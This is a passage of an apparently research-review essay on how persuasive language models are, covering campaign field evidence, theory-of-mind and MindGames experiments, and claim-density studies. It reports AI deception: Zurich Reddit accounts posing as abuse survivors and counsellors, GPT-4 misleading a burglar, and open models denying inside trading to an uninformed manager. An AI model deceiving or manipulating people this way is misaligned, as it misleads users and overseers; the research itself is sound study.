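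A campaign could send a single written message instead of holding a conversation. Simon reports that conversations in the large British experiment were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than static messages, so a single message kept about two-thirds of the effect. That loss is modest if many more people read the message. But models lose much of their advantage over people when they send single messages, since they most clearly outperformed human persuaders in conversation.

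The evidence supports the sceptics here, at least for conversations that a campaign starts. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations as long as theirs are hard to reproduce with people who aren't paid to take part.

### Reach and strength

A person has to receive a message before they can accept it, and Chen and colleagues point out that most research on AI persuasion has measured only acceptance. They therefore simulated the full cost of changing a voter's mind, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, and estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and $100 for traditional campaign methods. However, the traditional methods were much easier to scale up, because a campaign can buy more airtime to reach another million people but can't so easily find another million who want to chat.

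The group's second experiment had 5,267 participants and covered three issues. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the chatbot and replaced the teacher's video with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. The chatbot and the advertisements won over about the same share of people, but the advertisements raised average agreement slightly more, by 0.059 points on the five-point scale.

These results are out of date in one respect, because the same group later found that newer models were clearly more persuasive than a human advocate on video. A chatbot that persuades 50% more people at the same cost per conversation would cut the cost per persuaded voter by a third, but it would not increase the number of people willing to talk to it.

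Computing costs are a small part of the problem. A column summarised by Investor.bg estimates them at about $50,000 for a moderately well-funded campaign, and adds that getting voters to hold a long conversation may be difficult.

An invented example shows how the factors combine. A campaign contacts a million people, and some of them take part, by chatting with an AI or watching an advertisement to the end. Of every 100 who take part, a certain number become supporters who would not have done so otherwise, and only a share of this effect is left on election day. Multiplying the four numbers gives the extra supporters:

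people contacted × share who take part × effect × share of the effect left

| Method | Contacted | Take part | New supporters per 100 | Effect left | Extra supporters on election day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts, ten months before | 1,000,000 | 2% | 12 | 15% | 360 |
| AI texts, one month before | 1,000,000 | 2% | 12 | 55% | 1,320 |
| Video advertisement, one month before | 1,000,000 | 60% | 1 | 55% | 3,300 |

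The advertisement is a twelfth as persuasive as the conversation, but it wins two and a half times as many supporters because thirty times as many people see it. Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise its total to 2,640, which is still less than the advertisement's. If 20 per cent of people were willing to chat instead of 2 per cent, the total would rise tenfold, to 13,200. Greater persuasiveness alone could not achieve this, because 13,200 is more than the number of people the AI would talk with if only 2 per cent were willing to chat.

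Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about real media. The number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. The example also leaves out the opposing campaign, which could cancel some of the gains by sending its own AI texts. And if a conversation with an AI replaces one with a volunteer, AI's contribution is only the difference between their effects.

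This argument is strong for campaigns as they now work, but it applies less well if AI changes the other factors too. The number of volunteers limits how many conversations a small group can hold, but with AI the group can contact far more people for the same money. The share of people who take part could also rise quickly if the conversation happens in a chatbot they have already opened.

### Looking for effects outside the laboratory

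Tadepalli argues that if models persuade better than experts and any campaign can use them, the effects should be visible by now. His main example is the 2026 midterms. By the count he cites, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of it. If the advertisements had been effective, they should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

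This is weak evidence about the kind of persuasion the experiments measured. AI-generated advertisements are videos that AI tools helped to make, and viewers can't ask them questions. In one that Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* describes, a Senate candidate appears to laugh at cards reading "Death to America". Conversational AI was a much smaller business, and the campaigns that the two news reports name as using it were Democratic, including Parsi's and that of Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who paid $170,000 for a texting platform. Tadepalli's reasoning would then wrongly count the polling error as a sign that AI persuasion had worked, since 35,000 conversations across the country are far too few to move the polls by four points, and polls miss for many other reasons.

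A large effect on votes would also be surprising given the experimental results. Science News reports that the chatbots in the American election experiment rarely changed how people planned to vote, although they made people feel more warmly about the opposing candidate. That change in feeling could matter more where many voters are undecided.

Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations and rated each on a six-point scale for how far it had spread. None scored above 2, meaning that none had gained a real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These findings fit the argument about attention very well, but they mostly concern posts that nobody read and hardly test what happens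 when people do engage.

Linch weighs the same conflict between laboratory and field evidence and reaches a more hesitant conclusion. His best guess, which he holds with moderate uncertainty, is that current AI ranks somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasion, which he defines broadly to include building relationships and capturing attention. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rank, but he gives more weight to how little effect he sees in the world.

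Nobody has observed a large effect from language models in campaigns or propaganda. That doesn't justify Tadepalli's flat "no", because polls and election results cannot detect a small effect, and few campaigns have yet used, on a large scale, the method that worked in the laboratory.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested models on people who had not signed up for a study. They secretly ran accounts that posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment became public in 2025. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users in changing people's minds.

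The experiment was seriously unethical. The forum's users had not consented and did not know they were talking to a machine. The AI also invented identities to suit the argument, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Someone who had been abused could have confided in the supposed counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so its results never went through peer review.

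That alone is a reason to treat the 98th percentile with caution. A percentile is also only a rank, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds, by how much or for how long. And because the accounts used false identities, it's impossible to know how much of their success came from argument. A claim to have lived through something can be persuasive because other people feel unable to dispute it.

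In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments written in the style of the same forum, and GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Linch suggests that laboratory tests may not bring out everything a model can do, partly because laboratory researchers have to follow ethical rules. That may explain the gap, but the two tests also measured different things, since contractors judged an argument's quality and forum users reported whether it had changed their minds.

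Linch argues that the deception made the Zurich experiment more realistic, because someone who uses AI for propaganda or fraud won't follow a research code either. This is true of how the accounts behaved but less true of their audience. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and promised to consider them, so the accounts didn't have to compete for attention. The experiment is some evidence that models can persuade people outside a paid study, but it doesn't show that they can persuade people who don't want to engage.

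### Chatbots that people already use

Many people now start conversations with chatbots themselves, whereas the arguments about attention assume that a persuader has to interrupt people. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He said he usually votes Republican but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and he used the chatbot to discuss the Senate race and immigration. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures that NPR cites.

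This would remove the biggest obstacle in the invented example. If 30 per cent of a million people discussed the election with a chatbot a month before the vote, and the chatbot was as persuasive as the campaign's AI, the side it favoured would gain 19,800 supporters.

But ChatGPT was not trying to persuade Johnson. It told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote. Figures from experiments in which a model argues for one side therefore can't be applied to ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues do cite two studies as evidence that everyday exchanges with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, described a different effect to NPR, in which a chatbot might select information that supports what a person already leans towards, leaving them more confident without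 having learned much. An experiment that looks for movement towards one side could miss this, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

Outsiders are also trying to influence what chatbots tell people. Hindustan Times reports that candidates design their websites to be easy for AI systems to read. A security firm found dozens of apparently AI-generated sites posing as local newspapers, meant to trick chatbots into giving favourable coverage. Success would give a campaign access to an audience that had already chosen to listen. But finding such sites doesn't show that they changed the chatbots' answers or anyone's opinion.

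Daily use could also offset fading, but nobody has tested this. Suppose two points of a conversation's effect remain after most of it has faded. Ten conversations would leave 20 points if each added two, but might leave little more than two if the later ones mostly repeated arguments the person had already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether effects accumulate as a question for future research, and say that the practical importance of AI's small remaining lead may depend on the answer.

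### Influence that outsiders cannot see

Anyone can record a television advertisement and complain about it, but Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) argues that watchdogs cannot police chatbot conversations because only the user sees them. Sceptics may have failed to find AI persuasion partly because they could not see these conversations.

Companies that run chatbots can examine how people use them, which is how OpenAI could report on the propaganda operations. Campaigns can also read the transcripts of their AI texts. But independent researchers can seldom see these records, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose files are free to copy, and run it without any company monitoring its use. The Zurich accounts also looked like those of ordinary forum users.

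Secrecy makes the lack of observed influence weaker evidence that influence is small, but it is not evidence that influence is large. A very large effect in one direction would probably show up in election results or sales even if nobody had seen the conversations. A shift of one or two points among some voters, about the size of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues still found after ten months, could easily go unnoticed. To measure a shift that small, researchers would need to randomly vary what a widely used chatbot tells consenting users over several months and compare their opinions at the end.

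## Whether models persuade by language patterns or by modelling the listener

Language models clearly change people's minds in laboratory experiments, though researchers disagree about how much AI persuasion matters elsewhere. There are two main explanations of how models persuade. On the distributional account, a model learns from the speeches, adverts and arguments between strangers in its training data which words tend to follow when someone is trying to change another person's mind, and it persuades by reproducing those patterns. In this view, it can persuade a judge without representing what the judge believes, and it does.

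On the rival account, the model works out what the judge knows, believes and wants, which requires an ability called theory of mind. It then predicts how the judge would react to different messages and picks the one most likely to lead to the desired choice. The same disagreement arises over Turing tests, which a model might pass just by imitating casual writing.

### Three routes to the same transcript

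An invented example shows how Jones and Bergen's three routes to persuasive writing could work. A man tells a chatbot that he is avoiding the flu vaccine because he fears the side effects. The chatbot replies that many people share this worry, explains how long side effects usually last, and suggests booking a Friday appointment.

The chatbot may have learned this kind of reply from its pretraining text, which contains many conversations between nurses and worried patients. Or developers may have rewarded it during training for replies that changed people's minds. Jones and Bergen point out that such rewards could also lead a model to persuasive tricks that appear in no human example. An instruction such as "persuade this man to get vaccinated" can also prompt this kind of reply, because the model has learned that persuasive text tends to follow such instructions.

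All three routes could produce the same reply, word for word, and they often work together. For example, an instruction to persuade would achieve little if the model had not already learned persuasive language in training.

The routes explain where the behaviour came from, not what happens inside the model when it writes. Reward could teach a model a useful phrase, or teach it to keep track of a listener's beliefs if that earned more reward. Even pretraining might teach it to track beliefs. The man had just typed out what he was afraid of, so the chatbot may not have needed insight into his mind to write a reply that seems insightful.

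### What each account predicts

The two accounts make different predictions when the persuader has to find out what the judge believes. Asking a question uses a turn and rarely persuades anyone by itself, so it helps only if the answer changes what the persuader says next.

When the judge's views are hidden, a model that is modelling the judge should ask about them before arguing, and should do nearly as well as when it is told them in advance. If it relies on language patterns instead, it should start arguing straight away with points that usually work, and do much worse than when it is told the judge's views. To support the idea that it is modelling the judge, the model has to use the answers as well as ask questions, because it could copy the questions from sales scripts.

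The language-pattern and listener-modelling accounts make different predictions only if nothing but the right information will persuade the judge. Many people are open to a fluent argument that was not designed for them, so both accounts predict that a model will often persuade them.

### False-belief tests

Early evidence for the view that models persuade by modelling the listener came from tests that psychologists designed for children. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look in the basket when she returns.

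Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave ten models tasks of this kind and then tested whether they could create a false belief. In one task, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms contains an expensive item. GPT-4 pointed the burglar to the wrong room 98 per cent of the time. In a similar task with a misleading label on a box, it chose the deceptive option every time. Older models such as GPT-2 did no better than chance.

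In a harder version of the task, a friend warns the model that the burglar expects to be tricked, so the model should now protect the item by pointing to the room where it really is. GPT-4 did this only 12 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models apparently applied the solution to the easier task, as one would expect if they had learned a pattern. When Hagendorff asked the models to think step by step about what everyone in the story knew, GPT-4's score rose to 70 per cent, but ChatGPT's did not improve.

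The main objection to such tests is that descriptions of them, with the answers, are common in training text. Hagendorff tried to avoid this by writing the eight basic tasks himself, without templates from earlier research, and having GPT-4 produce 120 variants of each. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the exact questions, but the stories still had the structure of the classic tests. A model could also pass the Sally test by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without any concept of belief. Other researchers found that models' scores fell sharply after small changes to the stories.

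Hagendorff suggests that deceptive behaviour builds on patterns from descriptions of deception in training text, and that large models incorporate these deceptive strategies into their internal representations. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), it is still unclear whether the improvement between GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from size, memorisation or newer training methods.

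Shkolnikov adds that the prompt in these tasks states both what the burglar knows and what the model's goal is, so the model only has to reason from given facts. In a real conversation, a persuader usually has to find out what the other person thinks.

### The MindGames task

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a game called MindGames to test whether models can plan how to change another person's mental states so that the person acts in a certain way. They call this ability "planning theory of mind". Jones, of Jones and Bergen, was one of the researchers.

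In each round, a persuader chats with a target who must choose between three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose one particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects and may value the three things differently from the persuader.

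In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, but in the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask.

The first target was a scripted program. It answered truthfully when the persuader asked about its knowledge or values, but volunteered nothing. It accepted every fact about the proposals and always picked the proposal that best fit its values, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect.

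The next table shows one round, based on an example from the 2026 extension. The values for the five effects the target already knows are invented. The persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes increases in all three things.

| Effect on | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and control | None | None | Decrease (unknown to target) |
| Development speed | Increase (unknown to target) | Increase (unknown to target) | Increase |
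| Public trust | None | Increase (unknown to target) | None |

If an increase counts as one point and a decrease as minus one, the target's choice depends on what it has heard.

| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A's effect on speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (it keeps its earlier choice in a tie) |
| A's effect on speed and C's effect on safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
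| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To win, the persuader has to mention one advantage of A and one disadvantage of C, and say nothing about B. Praising A alone would not work, and neither would disclosing everything. The advantage of A would count against it if the target disliked development speed, so a persuader who cannot see the target's values needs to ask about them.

A persuader who reveals facts at random will occasionally win by luck. Of the nine effects, two are necessary, two would ruin the plan, and five make no difference. If the persuader picks an effect at random *n* times, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

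(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result is highest at six picks, at about 7.5 per cent. Moore and colleagues set a slightly stricter standard and asked whether persuaders won more than 10 per cent of their games.

### Reasoning models against the scripted target

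The 2025 experiment compared 124 people from Prolific with five models. Two of the models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The other three were GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78 per cent of its games and DeepSeek-R1 about 70 per cent, while people won 22 per cent and the other models 20 per cent or less. In the hidden condition, people won 29 per cent of their games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, whose result was not significantly above the 10 per cent standard.

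o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40 per cent of games, whereas no model did so in more than 23 per cent. People won no games after one message but 29 per cent after eight. The models did about equally well with one message or eight, so the models gained little from the conversation.

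Moore and colleagues then tried different instructions, with 20 hidden games per version. o1-preview won 60 per cent of games when it was first shown an example of a successful game, and 80 per cent when it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact. These results suggest that it could use what it learned about a target but tended not to ask questions unprompted.

GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more questions in these versions, in some cases in every game, but they did not win more often. This fits the distributional account better, since these models could ask the right questions without using the answers well.

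The 2026 extension, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model. o3 won 65 per cent of revealed games and 6 per cent of hidden ones. In a hidden game, people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts on average, while o3 asked 4.7 and disclosed 5.3.

In one published conversation, o3 began by praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It made the same case in its next two messages before asking whether the target wanted these things. The target disliked both. o3 eventually calculated scores from the target's answers, using made-up effect sizes, but it had already disclosed too much. One conversation is weak evidence, but in this one o3 was able to use the target's values and asked for them too late.

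The gap between people and models in the hidden condition has other possible explanations. The researchers mention limits on planning over several steps and on keeping track of who knows what. A model that learned from cooperative human conversations may also cope badly with a partner who never volunteers information. The program relied on GPT-4o to recognise questions, which missed 3 of the 17 messages that contained questions in a check of 74 messages, but people dealt with the same program and still won more often.

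The human result is not clear evidence of a theory of mind either. Some people won every game and others never won. On average, participants did no better when they could see the target's views, so many may have found the rules confusing.

### People as targets

The extension also replaced the program with human targets. In its second experiment, the researchers assigned values to the targets and paid a bonus for the choice that best fitted those values. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. Winning in the third experiment therefore meant changing a target's real preference, although the proposals were fictional.

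| Target | Persuader | Wins, views hidden | Wins, views revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Scripted program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

With human targets, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, even when it had to discover the target's views. But it asked very few questions in those games, averaging 0.4 in the role-play experiment and 0.6 in the third experiment. In the role-play experiment, it asked more questions (2.2) when it could already see the answers. A persuader planning around gaps in its knowledge would ask more questions when it couldn't see the answers.

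The researchers tested whether the information alone had won people over by calculating what the scripted program would have chosen after the same conversations. In the role-play games with hidden views, the program would have sided with o3 only 2 per cent of the time, whereas o3 actually succeeded 51 per cent of the time. In the third experiment, the figures were 12 and 66 per cent across both conditions.

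People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they volunteered what they wanted, so the persuader did not have to ask. They could also switch to the persuader's favourite when two proposals were equally good, which the program never did. In the role-play games, people's choices were almost never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were sometimes better, so their mistakes were not the main reason o3 won.

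Rhetoric probably helped too, especially in the third experiment. The game specifies only the direction of each effect, but o3 told one target that the ocean-energy plan o3 preferred had slow, shielded turbines and would spend 2 per cent of revenue on restoring kelp and coral. The target asked several follow-up questions and then chose that plan. These details would not have influenced the scripted program.

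The numbers from these two experiments are less reliable than those from the first. The researchers excluded about half of the completed role-play games, and more in the third experiment, because the target's first choice did not match the values they had assigned or estimated. This left o3 with only 18 revealed games in the third experiment, of which it won 17. When the researchers restored the excluded games, o3 still beat people in the revealed condition. In the third experiment, its lead in the hidden condition became statistically significant, but its improvement from seeing the target's views was no longer significant.

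The human persuaders did not plan much around their targets either. In the third experiment, they asked only 1.3 questions per hidden game, and the program would have sided with them in 4 per cent of games overall. Yet people playing against the program had shown that they could ask questions and use the answers when they had to. The researchers suggest that careful reasoning about another mind takes effort, so people avoid it when simpler methods work. The evidence that o3 could not model its targets therefore comes from its failure against the program. It also rarely asked human targets about their views, but that alone does not prove that it could not model them.

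### When the prompt states what the listener knows

Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, for a simpler form of sensitivity to the listener. In his scenario, an AI trader called Alpha has used a secret tip about a merger. When asked, it must either admit to its manager, Amy, that it had inside information or deny it. In some prompts, Amy already knew about the tip, and in others she did not. Shkolnikov measured the score the model gave each answer before the software picked one, so random choice could not affect the result.

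Both models leaned more towards denial when Amy didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This held even when denial brought no financial advantage. The models were therefore responding to what the listener knew, as they would have to if they persuade by modelling the listener.

However, the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov phrased the question. With positive wording, the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negative wording it was only 8 and 1. If the models had a stable representation of what Amy knew, the effect should have been more consistent across wordings. The models may partly have learned that characters in stories tend to confess to people who already know.

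In another comparison, he told the model that Alpha's aim was to maximise returns. This made denial more likely even when denial would forfeit the gains. The description of an ambitious trader may have prompted secrecy whether or not secrecy served the trader's aim. The comparison was exploratory, and checks suggested that the models sometimes got the payoffs wrong.

In these tests, the models chose between two fixed answers, with no human judge. The results show that a model's choice can depend on what the listener is said to know, but not that the model would infer or use that knowledge in a real conversation.

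### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs or intentions

Some philosophers and linguists think a language model cannot persuade by modelling the listener, because it cannot have beliefs about anything, including the judge. Jones and Bergen summarise a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which argues that a model learns only patterns in the form of language. On this view, a model may learn that the word "afraid" often appears near "needle", but it has no contact with fear or needles, and so lacks the access to meaning that beliefs and intentions require.

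On the other side, Jones and Bergen cite Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) among accounts in which models do have the right kind of connection to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein think this connection could be enough for a model to have intentions. Text records what people have seen and done, so a model that learns from it is linked to the world indirectly, much as a person can form beliefs about ancient Rome from books.

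*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes Levinstein and Herrmann, who call it a "very live possibility" that language models have beliefs, because beliefs might help them predict tokens. For instance, a system can more easily predict what a character in a detective novel will say next if it keeps track of which characters know about the murder. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would then favour such tracking.

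By this argument, the two accounts overlap. A model may have learned everything it knows from patterns in text and still represent what a listener believes, if doing so helped it reproduce those patterns. The distributional account is wrong if it rules out such a representation because of how the model learned. But the prediction argument doesn't establish that models form one, since a crude shortcut may predict most text nearly as well and be easier to learn.

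The answer also depends on what counts as a belief. *Can AI systems have free will?* defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a state to be achieved. By these definitions, many AI systems plausibly have both. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, under a wide range of philosophical theories, about language agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to plan and act. It notes that one family of theories might disagree, because those theories tie beliefs to the internal workings of human minds.

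MindGames cannot settle this dispute. A model might believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still have no idea what the judge thinks. If a model kept an accurate record of the judge's preferences and used it to choose arguments, Bender and Koller could still deny that the record was a belief. Whether or not it counts as a belief, how a model persuades depends on whether such a record exists and affects what the model says.

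Intentions are harder to identify in these experiments because the researchers supply the goal. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave the model only a reason to hide the tip with one that also spelled out the deceptive strategy. The models favoured denial much less under the first prompt, with a difference of about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even a model that had worked out the whole strategy alone would have been pursuing a goal that came from the prompt.

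### Newer reasoning models

The MindGames results rule out one popular argument for the listener-modelling account, that a model must understand people because it persuades them. OpenAI's o3 persuaded people while asking almost nothing about their views, and it lost nearly every game in which it needed the target's views but was not shown them. A simple version of the distributional account, that a model only recites generally persuasive wording, also fails. When o3 could see the target's views, it won 65 per cent of games against the scripted program, while random disclosures win at most 7.5 per cent, so it must have been choosing facts to suit the target.

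A fairly simple rule might be enough to win in the revealed condition. In the worked example, a persuader could mention whatever the target will like about A and dislike about C, and leave out B. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* calls such matching "associative" theory of mind, in contrast to a causal understanding of how beliefs and desires produce choices. The results are compatible with models relying on associative matching, but they don't prove it, because a causal understanding would also produce wins in the revealed condition. Models may have failed in the hidden condition because they didn't ask the target questions, as seems to have happened with o1-preview.

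Later models do better on other tests of theory of mind. In one experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI models read a false-belief story and estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. GPT-5 put almost all the probability on the place where the character believed the object was, while GPT-4o's answers varied widely. The objection about training text also applies to this test, because the model still reads a story and answers a question.

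*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) comes closer to the evidence needed to show that models persuade by modelling the listener. Its tasks required a model to give other agents particular beliefs, true or false, by planning a series of actions rather than through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks, more than the human participants, though changes of context affected it more than they affected people. Failure on ordinary theory-of-mind questions predicted failure on these tasks for some models, but not for GPT-5.

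GPT-5's success suggests that current models may not share o3's weakness. It does not show that they have overcome it, because planning actions is a different task from questioning a stranger and adapting an argument to the answers. Of the two OpenAI reasoning models that played MindGames, the newer one, o3, did no better than o1-preview against the scripted program in either condition. The models that out-persuaded champion debaters, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are newer than both and appear in neither MindGames paper. They may have won by modelling each judge or by giving every judge many good arguments.

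## Whether the amount of information, personal tailoring or confident wording does the work

A model could persuade people without understanding them if something in its messages is persuasive in itself. It can give far more facts than a person in the same time, fit its arguments to personal details, or sound more certain. The evidence is strongest for the amount of information, at least for changing opinions. Tailoring seems to add little in the largest experiments. One analysis of quiz conversations suggested that confident wording makes a model more persuasive, but a later study of political conversations did not support this.

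### Four possible sources of persuasiveness

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared the effects of model size, training, prompting and personal data. This is the large British study with 19 models whose results on size and conversation length were described earlier.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults gave the same kind of before-and-after ratings as participants in the later contest with debaters. Each persuasive conversation covered one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model, the prompt, any extra training, and whether the model received personal data about the participant.

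| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (companies' own models) | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
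| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |

Model size had the clearest effect among open-weight models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. It had no reliable effect among the companies' own models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although the two are thought to be the same size. OpenAI's later training probably explains this difference, which is slightly larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

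The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. The other method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a judge's opinion would change. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained less, possibly because their possible replies at each turn were too similar for the choice to matter.

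Each model also received one of eight prompts. The information prompt, an instruction to present a lot of facts and evidence, had an average effect of 10.6 points. A basic prompt, with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible, had an effect of 8.3 points. Two prompts based on research into human persuasion had smaller effects than the basic one. One was an instruction to argue from the judge's own moral values, and the other was to draw out the judge's views before arguing.

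### Counting the claims

To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of .87). With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, but its claims were also less accurate.

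Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Across all conditions, claim density explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect that was due to the conditions, and 75 per cent among the companies' own models.

Other results from the same study provide a check on these figures. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, 6.5 points above the overall average. These conversations averaged 22.1 claims, compared with the usual 5.6. At 0.30 points per claim, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points.

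The reward model's effect fits the explanation less well. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation with the open-weight models, which should have increased persuasion by about a third of a point, but it made them 2.32 points more persuasive. Most of that gain probably came from something else in the replies, such as a better choice of facts or a clearer argument.

### AI at human speed

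Hackenburg and colleagues tested the information explanation more directly in their 2026 experiments with debaters. AI's advantage there might have come from producing more text in the same amount of time, so in 1,396 conversations the researchers limited AI to about the same message length and writing speed as the elite debaters.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

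new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

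| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

(The debaters' claim counts follow from the reported effect of coaching, which added 1.6 claims, a rise of 54 per cent.)

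With the limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the restricted AI had about as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so judges leaving early doesn't explain why it lost its advantage.

The number of claims fell from about 37 to 12, which is slightly more than one and a half halvings (log₂(37/12) ≈ 1.62). The loss per halving was therefore

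4.2 / 1.62 ≈ 2.6 points

Counting claims in halvings allows for diminishing returns, since a fifth claim probably adds more than a thirty-fifth. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a logarithmic scale when they compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. On that scale, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in the groups' average effects.

The 2.6 points combine the effect of halving the claims with any direct effects of message speed and length, which the researchers changed at the same time. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest, and a short message has less room to explain why a fact matters. To isolate the effect of the number of claims, researchers would have to let AI write long, immediate replies and vary only how many claims they contain.

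The judges' ratings suggest that information was the main loss. On 100-point scales, ratings of the strength of AI's arguments and of how much judges had learned both fell by about 11.8 points. Judges also felt 6.8 points less understood and enjoyed the conversation 6.4 points less, but they rated AI 7.5 points more human.

A comparison with the coached debaters also suggests that 2.6 points per halving of the number of claims is too high. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters, so at that rate it should have beaten them by about 3.6 points. The measured difference was zero, and 3.6 points is well outside the confidence interval. Either the debaters achieved more with each claim, or the limits harmed the AI in ways unrelated to claims.

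Claim density still explains much of the difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone is a less likely explanation. AI's lead was larger among judges who knew less about the issue, who presumably had more to learn.

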